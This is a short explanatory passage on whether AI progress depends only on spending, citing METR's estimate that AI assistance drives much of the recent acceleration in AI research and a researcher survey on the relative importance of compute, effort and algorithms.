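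AI's help with AI research is the main reason to doubt that progress depends only on spending. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If investment stalled, companies would keep their existing AI researchers, but those researchers would still need computers for experiments. METR's finding is also about why progress sped up, so it doesn't imply that the original pace could continue without growing inputs.

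The limited survey evidence supports the same conclusion. Grace and colleagues asked researchers to imagine the previous decade with half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least if researcher effort or progress in algorithms had been halved. However, they considered every input important, and some probably misunderstood the question, since so many answered either 0 or 100 percent.
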